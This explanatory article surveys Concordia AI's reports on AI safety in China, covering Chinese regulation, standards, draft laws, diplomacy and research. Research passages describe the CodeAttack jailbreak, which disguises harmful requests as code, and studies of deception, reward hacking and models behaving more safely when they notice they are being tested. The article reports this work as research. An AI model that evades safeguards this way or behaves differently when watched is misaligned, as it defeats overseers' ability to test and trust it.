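# Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports after 2023

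## Concordia AI and its first report of October 2023

*State of AI Safety in China* is a series of surveys by Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing. The series covers what Chinese researchers, officials, companies and diplomats are doing about the dangers of advanced AI. Concordia published the first report, about 160 pages long, in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse updated it in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 107-slide deck dated 14 May 2024. A third edition came out in 2025. Concordia announced the fourth, along with an interactive companion website, on 14 July 2026 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. According to the show notes of *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast series from The Cognitive Revolution, Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the fourth edition,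 which covers July 2025 to June 2026.

Concordia wrote the early reports in response to claims that China did not care about the risks of AI or was unlikely to act on them. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast episode about the project, Ng recalled that some influential voices made these claims after the launch of ChatGPT and cast AI as a zero-sum contest between China and some Western countries. Ng asked how much China does care and whether it will do anything meaningful about the risks. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of the episode, Chinese officials and scientists know the risks well, and international coordination is "therefore quite possible". This conclusion is too quick, because two governments can both worry about a technology and still agree on nothing. A survey of this kind is much better evidence of the worry than of the prospects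 for agreement.

### The organisation

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. According to a biography on a Singapore government website, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), he previously worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan and is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Ng handles Concordia's international work, including its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track 2" dialogues (international talks between private experts, without officials), according to her University of Oxford profile, AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

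Concordia advises on AI safety and governance in China, supports technical safety research there, and works on international cooperation. By May 2024 it had run what it describes as the first AI safety and alignment fellowship in China. It had also co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment at the 2023 conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a leading research institute, and taken a post as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. Its newsletter then had just over 700 subscribers, in AI labs, governments, think tanks and the press.

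Since then, Concordia AI has also begun testing models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform plots the capability of 47 models against their safety in five areas, from cyberattack to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Concordia launched the platform's second version on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual gathering in Shanghai where Chinese leaders and companies present their AI plans. It also runs a safety forum there, and the 2026 speakers included Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

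Concordia AI trains some of the researchers, convenes some of the meetings and grades some of the products that its State of AI Safety in China reports cover.

### The findings of October 2023

*State of AI Safety in China*, the baseline for the later reports, found that China had already built strong regulatory tools, chiefly an algorithm registry and safety reviews for certain AI services, but that regulators were not using them against the risks of the most capable models. At least thirteen notable Chinese labs had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year. Much of this work was on robustness and on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Chinese researchers' safety tests did not look for dangerous capabilities. Experts had begun to debate extreme risks openly at the main conferences, and President Xi Jinping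 had just announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. Companies remained largely passive about self-governance. There was too little data on public opinion to conclude much.

The most consequential of these findings is that the registry and the reviews *could* be used against frontier risks, though they had not been. A year later, Ng was still describing this as a possibility. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Ng (2024) gave the example of biological weapons. If regulators came to fear that AI might help someone build one, they could plausibly tell developers to test for it in the self-assessments they already submit. This is a reasonable prediction, since it is easier for a bureaucracy to extend an existing form than to create a new one. The later editions are the place to check whether regulators did anything similar.

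### What falls inside the survey

For the 2024 update, Zhou and colleagues took their scope from the Bletchley summit. They cover "frontier AI", which includes both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous domains such as bioengineering. A chart places example systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 count as frontier models, but GPT-3 does not. AlphaGo, which plays a board game, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both examples of low-risk narrow systems. AlphaFold is a tool for biologists, so the boundary between low-risk and dangerous narrow systems is a matter of judgement.

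The threshold has a practical effect on the research figures as well, because the count of papers leaves out safety work on smaller models.

The update also distinguishes safety from security. Zhou and colleagues use "safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "security" to mean protection of the systems themselves from attack. Because the update is about safety, it leaves out the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the security of a model's data, and the physical security of the places where companies develop AI. It also leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because it covers only non-military risks. It does include two topics that might be considered security: the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of models against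 adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make models fail.

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security". Where the meaning is unclear, Zhou and colleagues translate it as "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, does the same in the title of Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Even this translation is incomplete, because Chinese officials and engineers also use the term for content security, which neither English definition quite covers. Content security is the control of what a model may say, including on politics.

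The AI safety benchmark from the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), where Concordia has its committee post, is hard to classify as frontier safety work. Most of it concerns content security and data security, but it also has tests for AI "consciousness", which look for a model "appealing for rights" or showing "anti-humanity tendencies". These tests are such a small part of the benchmark that counting it as frontier safety work would overstate Chinese interest in loss of control. But readers of a survey that left it out would not learn that an influential, state-backed industry body had begun to test for something of the kind. Zhou and colleagues include it and say what most of it is about, which seems the best available answer, but it means that a foreign reader can learn very little from the number of Chinese "AI safety" documents alone.

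The term's political meaning is also expanding. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports on a July 2026 study in which two research groups found that officials have increasingly written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI. There is disagreement over whether Chinese and Western ideas of safety are nonetheless converging, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the sceptical case.

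### Who makes the rules

In its review of 2024 in the *AI Safety in China* newsletter, Concordia describes Chinese AI governance as having five layers: guidance from the national leadership, national regulations and policies, ethics reviews for science and technology, voluntary standards, and the actions of local governments. The regulations and standards mostly determine what companies must show before they release a product.

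Binding rules come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of generative AI. Ng explained that by late 2024 there were three, covering recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (such as deepfakes) and generative AI services. All three grew out of worries about social stability and data security. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must complete a safety self-assessment and register the service, which goes through a provincial review and then a national one. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says companies deal with CAC every week and sometimes every day. He also recalls that for roughly six months in 2023, CAC kept Chinese companies from launching their competitors to ChatGPT while officials wrote the requirements.

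Voluntary standards come from other bodies, chiefly TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which sits under the Standardization Administration of China. Companies may ignore these standards in principle, but in practice regulations and standards depend on each other, most clearly in the rules for generative AI. The regulation requires developers to assess themselves, and the assessment largely follows a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. Under that document, according to Zhou and colleagues, developers must check at least 4,000 samples from their training data, of which 96% must comply. It also mentions long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but has no concrete test for any of them. Zhou and colleagues call the document China's first national standard on generative AI security. Ng's later account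 more precisely describes it as a technical document that TC260 was still turning into a national voluntary standard, which would carry more authority.

A "voluntary" text can therefore matter a good deal once a regulator relies on it, while other texts remain research. A later issue of Concordia's newsletter, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covers both a binding regulation and a research report. Article 14 of the new regulation on AI companions forbids companies to offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. The 90-page report, from TC260, describes the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and could shape a future standard. TC260 now has a working group dedicated to AI safety, and Concordia interprets its creation in *AI Safety in China #26* as a sign that the committee is giving the subject higher priority.

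Around these two bodies stand several that advise, test or convene:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It runs safety benchmarks, and some of its former leaders have gone on to government posts.
- AIIA, the industry alliance, works closely with CAICT, and four central government departments oversee it.
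- The Cyber Security Association of China answers to CAC. Zhou and colleagues expected it to keep mainly to content security and cybersecurity.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025, when leading Chinese institutions launched it at the AI Action Summit in France. As Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China #19*, they presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment, with substantial obstacles at home and rising tension abroad. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at WAIC, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* of the newsletter on that conference.

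### Readers and interests

The surveys have reached the foreign audience that Concordia wrote them for. Tse handed the first report to other participants at Bletchley. Concordia then briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Ding recommended it in his newsletter, and Politico and Sixth Tone covered it.

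Concordia's access has since widened. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and others at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, according to Maxwell (2026), *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, which cites reporting by Politico. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia. Ng said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Concordia may be one of very few sources for people who have such questions but don't know Chinese.

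In the 2024 update, Concordia discloses that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and that it advises on policy in the field it surveys. It says that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it, that its paid work for these companies was unrelated to the report, and that it believes its findings result from objective analysis. This is more than many think tanks disclose, but Concordia does not name the clients or state the sums, so readers cannot tell whether Zhipu AI, DeepSeek or Ant Group, all of which the slides cover, have been clients.

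The post at AIIA is easier to trace. Zhou and colleagues single out the alliance's safety committee as its most active part on frontier safety, but they mention Concordia's role as deputy chief expert only near the end of the deck, in a list of achievements one slide before the disclosure. This does little harm here, since they also report that the committee's benchmark was mostly about content and data. Concordia's public commitment to cooperation with China probably matters more than any fee, because it gives the organisation a reason to find Chinese concern about AI wherever it can. However, both early reports include much that a promoter would have left out, such as the passive companies and the missing tests for dangerous capabilities. Concordia has also published its database of papers and research groups, so anyone who doubts the count can redo it.

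## What the May 2024 update found

For the May 2024 update of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse built their database from papers and preprints that appeared between April 2023 and May 2024. A paper qualified if it dealt with the safety of frontier models and Chinese authors contributed substantially. They sorted the papers into research directions adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. In this scheme, alignment means controlling what a system tends to do, and robustness means resistance to outside disturbance. Systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Monitoring includes interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, and tests for dangerous abilities.

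The May 2024 update found nearly 15 AI safety papers a month over the previous six months, about two and a half times the average of 6 a month over the seven months before that. Alignment was the largest category.

However, Zhou and colleagues do not say how fast Chinese research on large models as a whole was growing. It probably grew very quickly in the year after ChatGPT, so the number of safety papers could have multiplied without their share of the field rising. The filter may also exaggerate the increase. If a team attacked small models in 2022 and ran the same kind of attack on Llama 2 in 2023, the second paper counts as new frontier safety research even though only the model changed. Still, by the spring of 2024 a new Chinese paper on frontier safety was appearing about every two days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in China was working on the problem.

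### Why 13 groups became 11

The list of key research groups got shorter over the same period. Zhou and colleagues included a group if at least one of its researchers was an "anchor author" of three or more papers in the database. Anchor authors are the last two or three people named on a paper, who probably guided the research. The criteria for the October 2023 list had been much less strict.

Zhou and colleagues dropped five of the original 13 groups because they had published too little relevant work since then. They merged two of the remaining eight, both at Tsinghua University, because Huang Minlie had led the relevant work at both. They then added four groups, bringing the total to 11: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, a computer vision lab at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Tsinghua's natural language processing lab.

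So the fall is not evidence of decline, and readers can't infer a trend from the two lists. The rule can also exclude a lab with more papers than one it includes. A lab with six papers, two guided by each of three professors, does not qualify, while a lab with three papers guided by one professor does. The term "Chinese" is loose here, since researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's safety work and another of the 11 groups is Microsoft Research Asia.

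Zhou and colleagues also tried to judge research quality. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had a major research honour. Six groups had an anchor author with a best-paper award or nomination at one of nine leading machine learning conferences, and seven had one in a Stanford index of the most cited 2% of scientists in each field. They infer that the groups' future safety research "is likely to be high quality".

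This inference is weak, largely for reasons Concordia itself acknowledges. It calls the measures incomplete and lagging. The researchers reported the awards themselves, and the citation index stops at the end of 2022, before any paper in the database appeared. The honours are therefore for earlier work, much of it presumably not about safety. A professor with a prize for machine translation can probably attract good students and run a competent experiment, but may still pick safety problems that don't matter much. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put a ByteDance paper on "unlearning" (making a trained model forget particular material) on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. This is better evidence because it is a judgement of the safety work itself, though it covers only one paper and gets only a line in the slides.

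### What the papers did

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* describes a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions. The researchers rewrote harmful requests as computer code and asked models to complete the program. This attack, CodeAttack, got past the safeguards of each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, more than 80% of the time. It worked better when the input looked less like ordinary language, and better in rarer programming languages than in common ones. This is probably because developers had trained their models to refuse requests in prose and the training did not carry over to code. Two of the paper's authors had been fellows in Concordia's own safety programme.

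A group at Tianjin University studied whether a model's grasp of human values carries over from one language to another. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12*, the researchers looked inside three families of models for patterns representing seven concepts, such as fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. They found such patterns across the languages and could use them to transfer alignment between languages. How well this worked depended on the mix of languages in the model.

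Chinese safety tests did not cover dangerous capabilities in October 2023, but within seven months new benchmarks had begun to fill this gap. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. The Tianjin group's OpenEval tests for power-seeking and self-awareness. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry. These are early efforts, and answering a question about chemical weapons does not show that a model could help someone build one.

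Interpretability had the least research of any area in the database. Zhou and colleagues give two examples: a Peking University paper in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity what it represented other people as believing, and a project under Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong to design a model whose workings are mathematically transparent from the start. They admit that their filter partly explains the gap, because it excludes the smaller models that much interpretability research uses. The database therefore can't be used to tell whether China was weak in interpretability or did the research on models too small to be included.

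### Rules and draft laws

China introduced no new binding regulation on frontier AI in the six months before the update. The registration system from 2023 remained in place, and by the spring at least 117 generative AI products and more than 900 deep synthesis algorithms had gone through it. Each registration requires a safety self-assessment signed by at least three responsible people, normally including the company's legal representative.

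What goes into the assessment comes mostly from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the February document that sets numerical tests:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
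| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are harm to other people's rights, unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine, and commercial violations such as copyright infringement. The questions a model should answer, shown in the last row of the table, include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all questions about Chinese politics.

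The document has one sentence on long-term risks, such as deception and self-replication, and sets no tests for them. That sentence is in chapter 4, but the assessment only has to cover chapters 5 to 8, so under this document a company could file a complete report without mentioning these risks.

Concordia wondered at the time whether later standards would add tests for biological misuse and loss of control. The document became a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the numerical tests and adds regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Ng had picked out the self-assessment as the place where regulators could add frontier tests, but the new text for it adds no tests for either risk and drops the sentence on long-term risks. TC260 did discuss frontier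 risks at length in another 2024 document, its AI Safety Governance Framework.

The government had announced a national AI law in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote their own versions. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published one in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024. It proposed a new government agency for AI and a "negative list" of risky applications that would need approval in advance. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sits on the UN's AI advisory body, led the group that published the other version in March 2024.

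Zhang's draft is easier on developers. Concordia AI explains that it has no negative list, creates no new agency, and exempts free, open-source models. It does have a category of "critical AI systems", which developers would have to register and test every year. This includes foundation models above a "certain" scale, which the drafters did not specify. Article 77 would require developers of general-purpose AI to align it with human values and report regular safety reviews to the government. The drafters define such AI by the breadth of its abilities, not by comparison with human intelligence, so the article could apply to systems well below human level.

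Officials from the legislature's legal commission, CAC and two ministries attended a meeting on Zhang's draft, so it had influential readers, but it was still a proposal by academics. The State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation" in May 2024, but by October Ng was reporting that a senior official of the legislature seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials. The drafts are good evidence that Chinese legal scholars took frontier risks seriously, though they are a poor guide to what the law would be.

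Top leaders sent mixed signals. In its annual work report, the government launched an "AI+" initiative to spread applications of AI and did not mention large models or general AI. The science minister, Yin Hejun, argued in a magazine overseen by CAC that "development is the greatest security". Research funding was modest. The National Natural Science Foundation invited its first projects on value alignment in a call worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of the call's six research directions concerned safety.

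### Diplomacy and the claim of convergence

China's diplomacy produced more in these months than its regulation did. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories promised to support international research on frontier AI safety. In March 2024 it was one of more than 120 countries that co-sponsored *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The United States introduced the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution is non-binding and mostly concerns development and the digital divide, with one section on matters such as testing and risk management.

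On 6 May, during Xi's visit to Paris, China and France issued a joint statement on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence*, they pledged to take effective measures against AI's risks. China also said it was willing to help prepare France's 2025 summit, where Chinese institutions later launched CnAISDA.

The first talks on AI between the Chinese and American governments took place in Geneva on 14 May, the date on the update, so Zhou and colleagues could write only that there were "hints" that frontier safety would be on the agenda. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive and said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, the two sides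 exchanged views on risks and governance, and China argued for a leading role for the UN and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides agreed on little beyond the fact that AI brings both opportunities and risks. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, is more positive, arguing that neither side had expected results and that the meeting set a precedent at a tense time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that by that autumn both governments were indicating that a second round was likely.

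Below the level of governments, Zhou and colleagues counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. (Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts.) Only two of the eight dealt mainly with frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry.

One of the two, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), produced the most specific text of the period. Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others convened it, first in England in October 2023 and then in Beijing in March 2024. At Beijing, 24 experts signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

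- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

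Some of these lines concern what a system can do, which evaluators could in principle test before release. The line on power concerns what a system does, so a developer may learn only afterwards that a model has crossed it, and "unduly" can be read in many ways. The signatories wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to carry the burden of proof. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

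The Chinese signatories included former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhipu AI chief executive Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, who signed in a personal capacity. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on FAR.AI's website. The signatories made no binding commitments. Participants at a later meeting in Venice called AI safety a "global public good", according to Tsinghua AIR, a research institute at Tsinghua University.

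Zhou and colleagues conclude from the official events that there was "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Compared with early 2023 this is right, if "views" means the belief that advanced AI is dangerous enough to talk about. It is much less clear that the powers were converging on what to do or whom to work with. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, but China is not on the list published by the UK government (2023). At the Seoul summit later in May 2024, China again stayed outside the group of countries that promised to build a network of AI safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, though Zhipu AI signed the voluntary commitments for companies. China thus joined the declarations of principle but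 not the practical work on testing. Concordia had been more guarded in its March newsletter than in the update's summary, warning that tension between the two countries would slow cooperation on AI risks and might prevent it, even where cooperation served both.

### What companies disclosed

Three Chinese developers described their safety work when they released new models, but Zhou and colleagues found little about frontier risks in the descriptions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory said it trained InternLM2 with a new method to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model earns high scores in training without doing what people wanted. It gave no measure of whether the method worked, and it tested the model mainly for performance, which is odd because the laboratory also built SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. DeepSeek wrote that its ultimate aim was alignment with human values but reported no safety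 benchmarks for DeepSeek-V2.

Zhipu AI defined safety as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, spoke of working on "superalignment", but the company had published no research on it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the company was acting on the Beijing red lines, which Zhang Peng had signed.

The boldest claim came from Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president at Ant Group, who said in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on the company's large models worked on ethics. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody outside Ant can verify the figure, but they cite as partial support an international standard on security testing for language models, which Ant employees took the lead in writing. That seems generous, because the standard shows only that Ant had some people who knew about adversarial attacks, which could be true even if the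 share were 2%. "Ethics" could also cover a wide range of work, including content moderation.

Alibaba and Tencent published long reports that discussed frontier risks. Zhou and colleagues had not seen such reports from Chinese labs before, but they wrote that how any of these companies made safety decisions internally remained "largely a black box".

### Experts and the public

Senior Chinese experts had become more willing to specify what share of resources should go to safety. Kai-Fu Lee (founder of the start-up 01.AI), Zhang Ya-Qin (a dean at Tsinghua) and Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI) each named a minimum of between 10% and 20% of staff or funding. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang had also signed the IDAIS call for a one-third share, so their lower figures may be closer to what they thought Chinese companies would accept.

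Officials were also starting to read warnings about AI, though from only a handful of people. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, wrote in two party newspapers that general AI could lead to human extinction. A researcher at a think tank under the State Council published an analysis of how language models and biological design tools could make biological weapons easier to develop. Concordia AI considered it one of the first in-depth Chinese studies of the subject.

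There was hardly any evidence about public opinion. The one new poll, by the state-backed outlet The Paper in March 2024, found that 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what the pollsters meant by loss of control. They also did not ask how people weigh AI's dangers against its benefits. Zhou and colleagues write that the Chinese public "still seem" to expect more good than harm from AI, but they put an asterisk on "seem".

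## What the 2025 edition found

In early 2025, between the update and the third edition, Concordia AI reviewed 2024 in its newsletter and made projections for 2025. These projections are a useful check on how well Concordia understood where China was heading.

The most important event in the review is the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets domestic goals about once every five years. The plenum called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" and listed AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. In a later study guide, the party warned against sacrificing safety for development, a different emphasis from the science minister's earlier remark that development is the greatest security. Concordia predicted that officials would certainly carry out the plenum's instruction, but did not know whether they would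 use an AI law, new institutions or something else.

Concordia also expected Chinese safety research to match, and perhaps exceed, its 2024 pace. It thought Chinese companies might begin to receive independent safety ratings as they expanded abroad. More tentatively, it suggested that China could be open to continuing its AI dialogue with the United States under Donald Trump, citing the two governments' November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

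Research grew faster than it had in 2024, and the first ratings came out by the summer. The talks with the United States did not resume. Tse (2025), in the Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, noted that the two governments had last met to discuss AI's risks in May 2024. The plenum's instruction led to standards, an emergency plan and much attention from senior officials, but not to an AI law.

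### More papers and more groups

Concordia's review put Chinese output at about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from about 7 in 2023. Because the rate was steady throughout 2024, Concordia suggested that interest might have levelled off, but output then rose again. Tse wrote in August 2025 that the volume of papers had more than doubled over the past year, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's count for June 2025 as around 36. The June count is weak evidence because it covers a single month, just after the submission deadline of a major machine learning conference, when many researchers post preprints. But Tse's figure covers a full year and also shows an increase.

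The number of key research groups, counted by the same three-paper rule both times, also rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. Concordia suggested that more Chinese researchers might be making frontier safety their main work.

The number of groups could also have doubled because of how they are counted. The database starts in April 2023, and if papers from any date count towards the three needed to qualify, a professor who guides one safety paper every seven months will eventually qualify without doing any more safety work than before. Concordia's monthly averages imply that the database held roughly 130 papers in May and 260 in December. The number of papers therefore doubled along with the number of groups, which is about what one would expect if the researchers' habits had not changed. A count of groups with three papers in the past twelve months would be a much better measure.

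Company labs went from two of the 11 groups to five of the 24, so their share rose only slightly, from about 18% to 21%.

Alignment and robustness were still the largest research areas in 2024. Interpretability, which had the fewest papers in the May update, grew both in number of papers and as a share of the total. Some of the new work looked for the neurons or layers that make a model behave safely. Agents were also becoming a popular topic. Seventeen papers had "agent" in their titles, and Concordia expected more such papers in 2025.

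Some spring 2025 papers covered in Concordia's newsletter show how close Chinese research topics had come to those of Western safety researchers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), a team whose anchor authors came from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained models to check their own reasoning for signs of deception. The training rewarded honest reasoning as well as safe answers. It cut deceptive behaviour by 43.8% on the team's own benchmark, which covers five kinds of deception.

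A preprint from Fudan University gives a reason to be careful with that number. Researchers gave models situations that hinted, some more openly than others, that they were being tested, then read the models' reasoning to see if they had noticed. More capable models were more likely to notice and to behave more safely as a result. Some of the improvement on any deception benchmark could therefore come from models recognising that they are being tested.

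Two papers on unlearning also conflict. Researchers led by Zhang Min, a dean at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, first locked the neurons that hold useful knowledge and then trained the model to get worse at producing unsafe answers. They reported a three- to fourfold gain in safety for a loss of about 0.15% in usefulness. But a team from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found that many unlearning methods only suppress knowledge, and that it comes back after very little retraining. This matters a great deal in China because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads them can do the retraining.

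### Standards without a law

China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, according to Tse in Time, who links the figure to the 2025 edition. The figure is good evidence that the standards bodies were busy, but it does not show which risks the standards address.

Three of the standards deal with generative AI, and the Standardization Administration of China released their final versions on 25 April 2025. One is the basic security standard that grew out of TC260's February 2024 document. The second covers training data and includes checks for false statements in synthetic data. The third covers data annotation, the work of labelling examples and rating answers for a model to learn from. All three are officially voluntary, but Concordia AI explains that they are binding in practice because companies have to submit documents such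 as their keyword lists and test questions when they register a service.

The final annotation standard is easier to meet than the draft. It requires 3% of annotations to be for security, down from 30%, so a company with a million annotations would need 30,000 for security instead of 300,000. It also adds a minimum of 200 training examples for each of the 31 listed risks, or 6,200 in total, which a large developer could meet easily.

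Like the basic standard, the other two do not deal with frontier risks. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of possible future standards work that included loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Later that year, a standards body released guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found only a brief reference to frontier risks in them. Chinese developers still had no numerical targets for limiting a model's help with cyberattacks, although they had detailed ones for political content.

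A comprehensive AI law was further off than before. In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said that officials were preparing a draft, but in the 2025 plan it promised only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, who led one of the two scholarly drafts, argued in two official newspapers that the approach was changing and had not stalled. In Zhang's account, legislators would first adapt existing laws (for example, by adding assisted driving to the Road Traffic Safety Law), then pass small, specific rules, and write a comprehensive law later. Concordia broadly accepts this reading.

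Zhang may well be right about the plan, since a legislative official had described a similar one in July 2024. But the first results were modest. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025, they added a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements. Scholars kept improving their drafts, and a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences added whistleblower protections, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025). These could be valuable because outsiders can see little of the industry's internal safety decisions.

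### What the regulators enforce

CAC was using its regulatory powers. Companies registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, bringing the total to 302. Before each registration, regulators get access to the model to check its performance. American developers faced no comparable requirement at the time.

Tse adds that regulators recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and links to a CAC notice from June 2025. That is more than ten times the number of services that had registered by the end of 2024, so most of the products were probably small apps rather than well-known chatbots. The removals show that China enforces its AI rules, but they show very little about frontier safety, because none of the rules the products could have broken required a test for dangerous capabilities.

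The 2025 edition describes enforcement less favorably than Tse's article does. According to the report, CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology enforce rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly. A company may therefore be very careful during a crackdown and much less careful six months later. This kind of enforcement could be tolerable for offensive content, which a company can delete afterwards, but it is poorly suited to dangerous models with published weights, because nobody can recall them.

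### From Paris to the United Nations

At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes of a car and warned that disorderly competition over AI was a "gray rhino", a probable event with a large impact. In February China took part in the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA. In May China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, but China's summary of the dialogue was so general that Concordia AI could not tell whether frontier risks were discussed.

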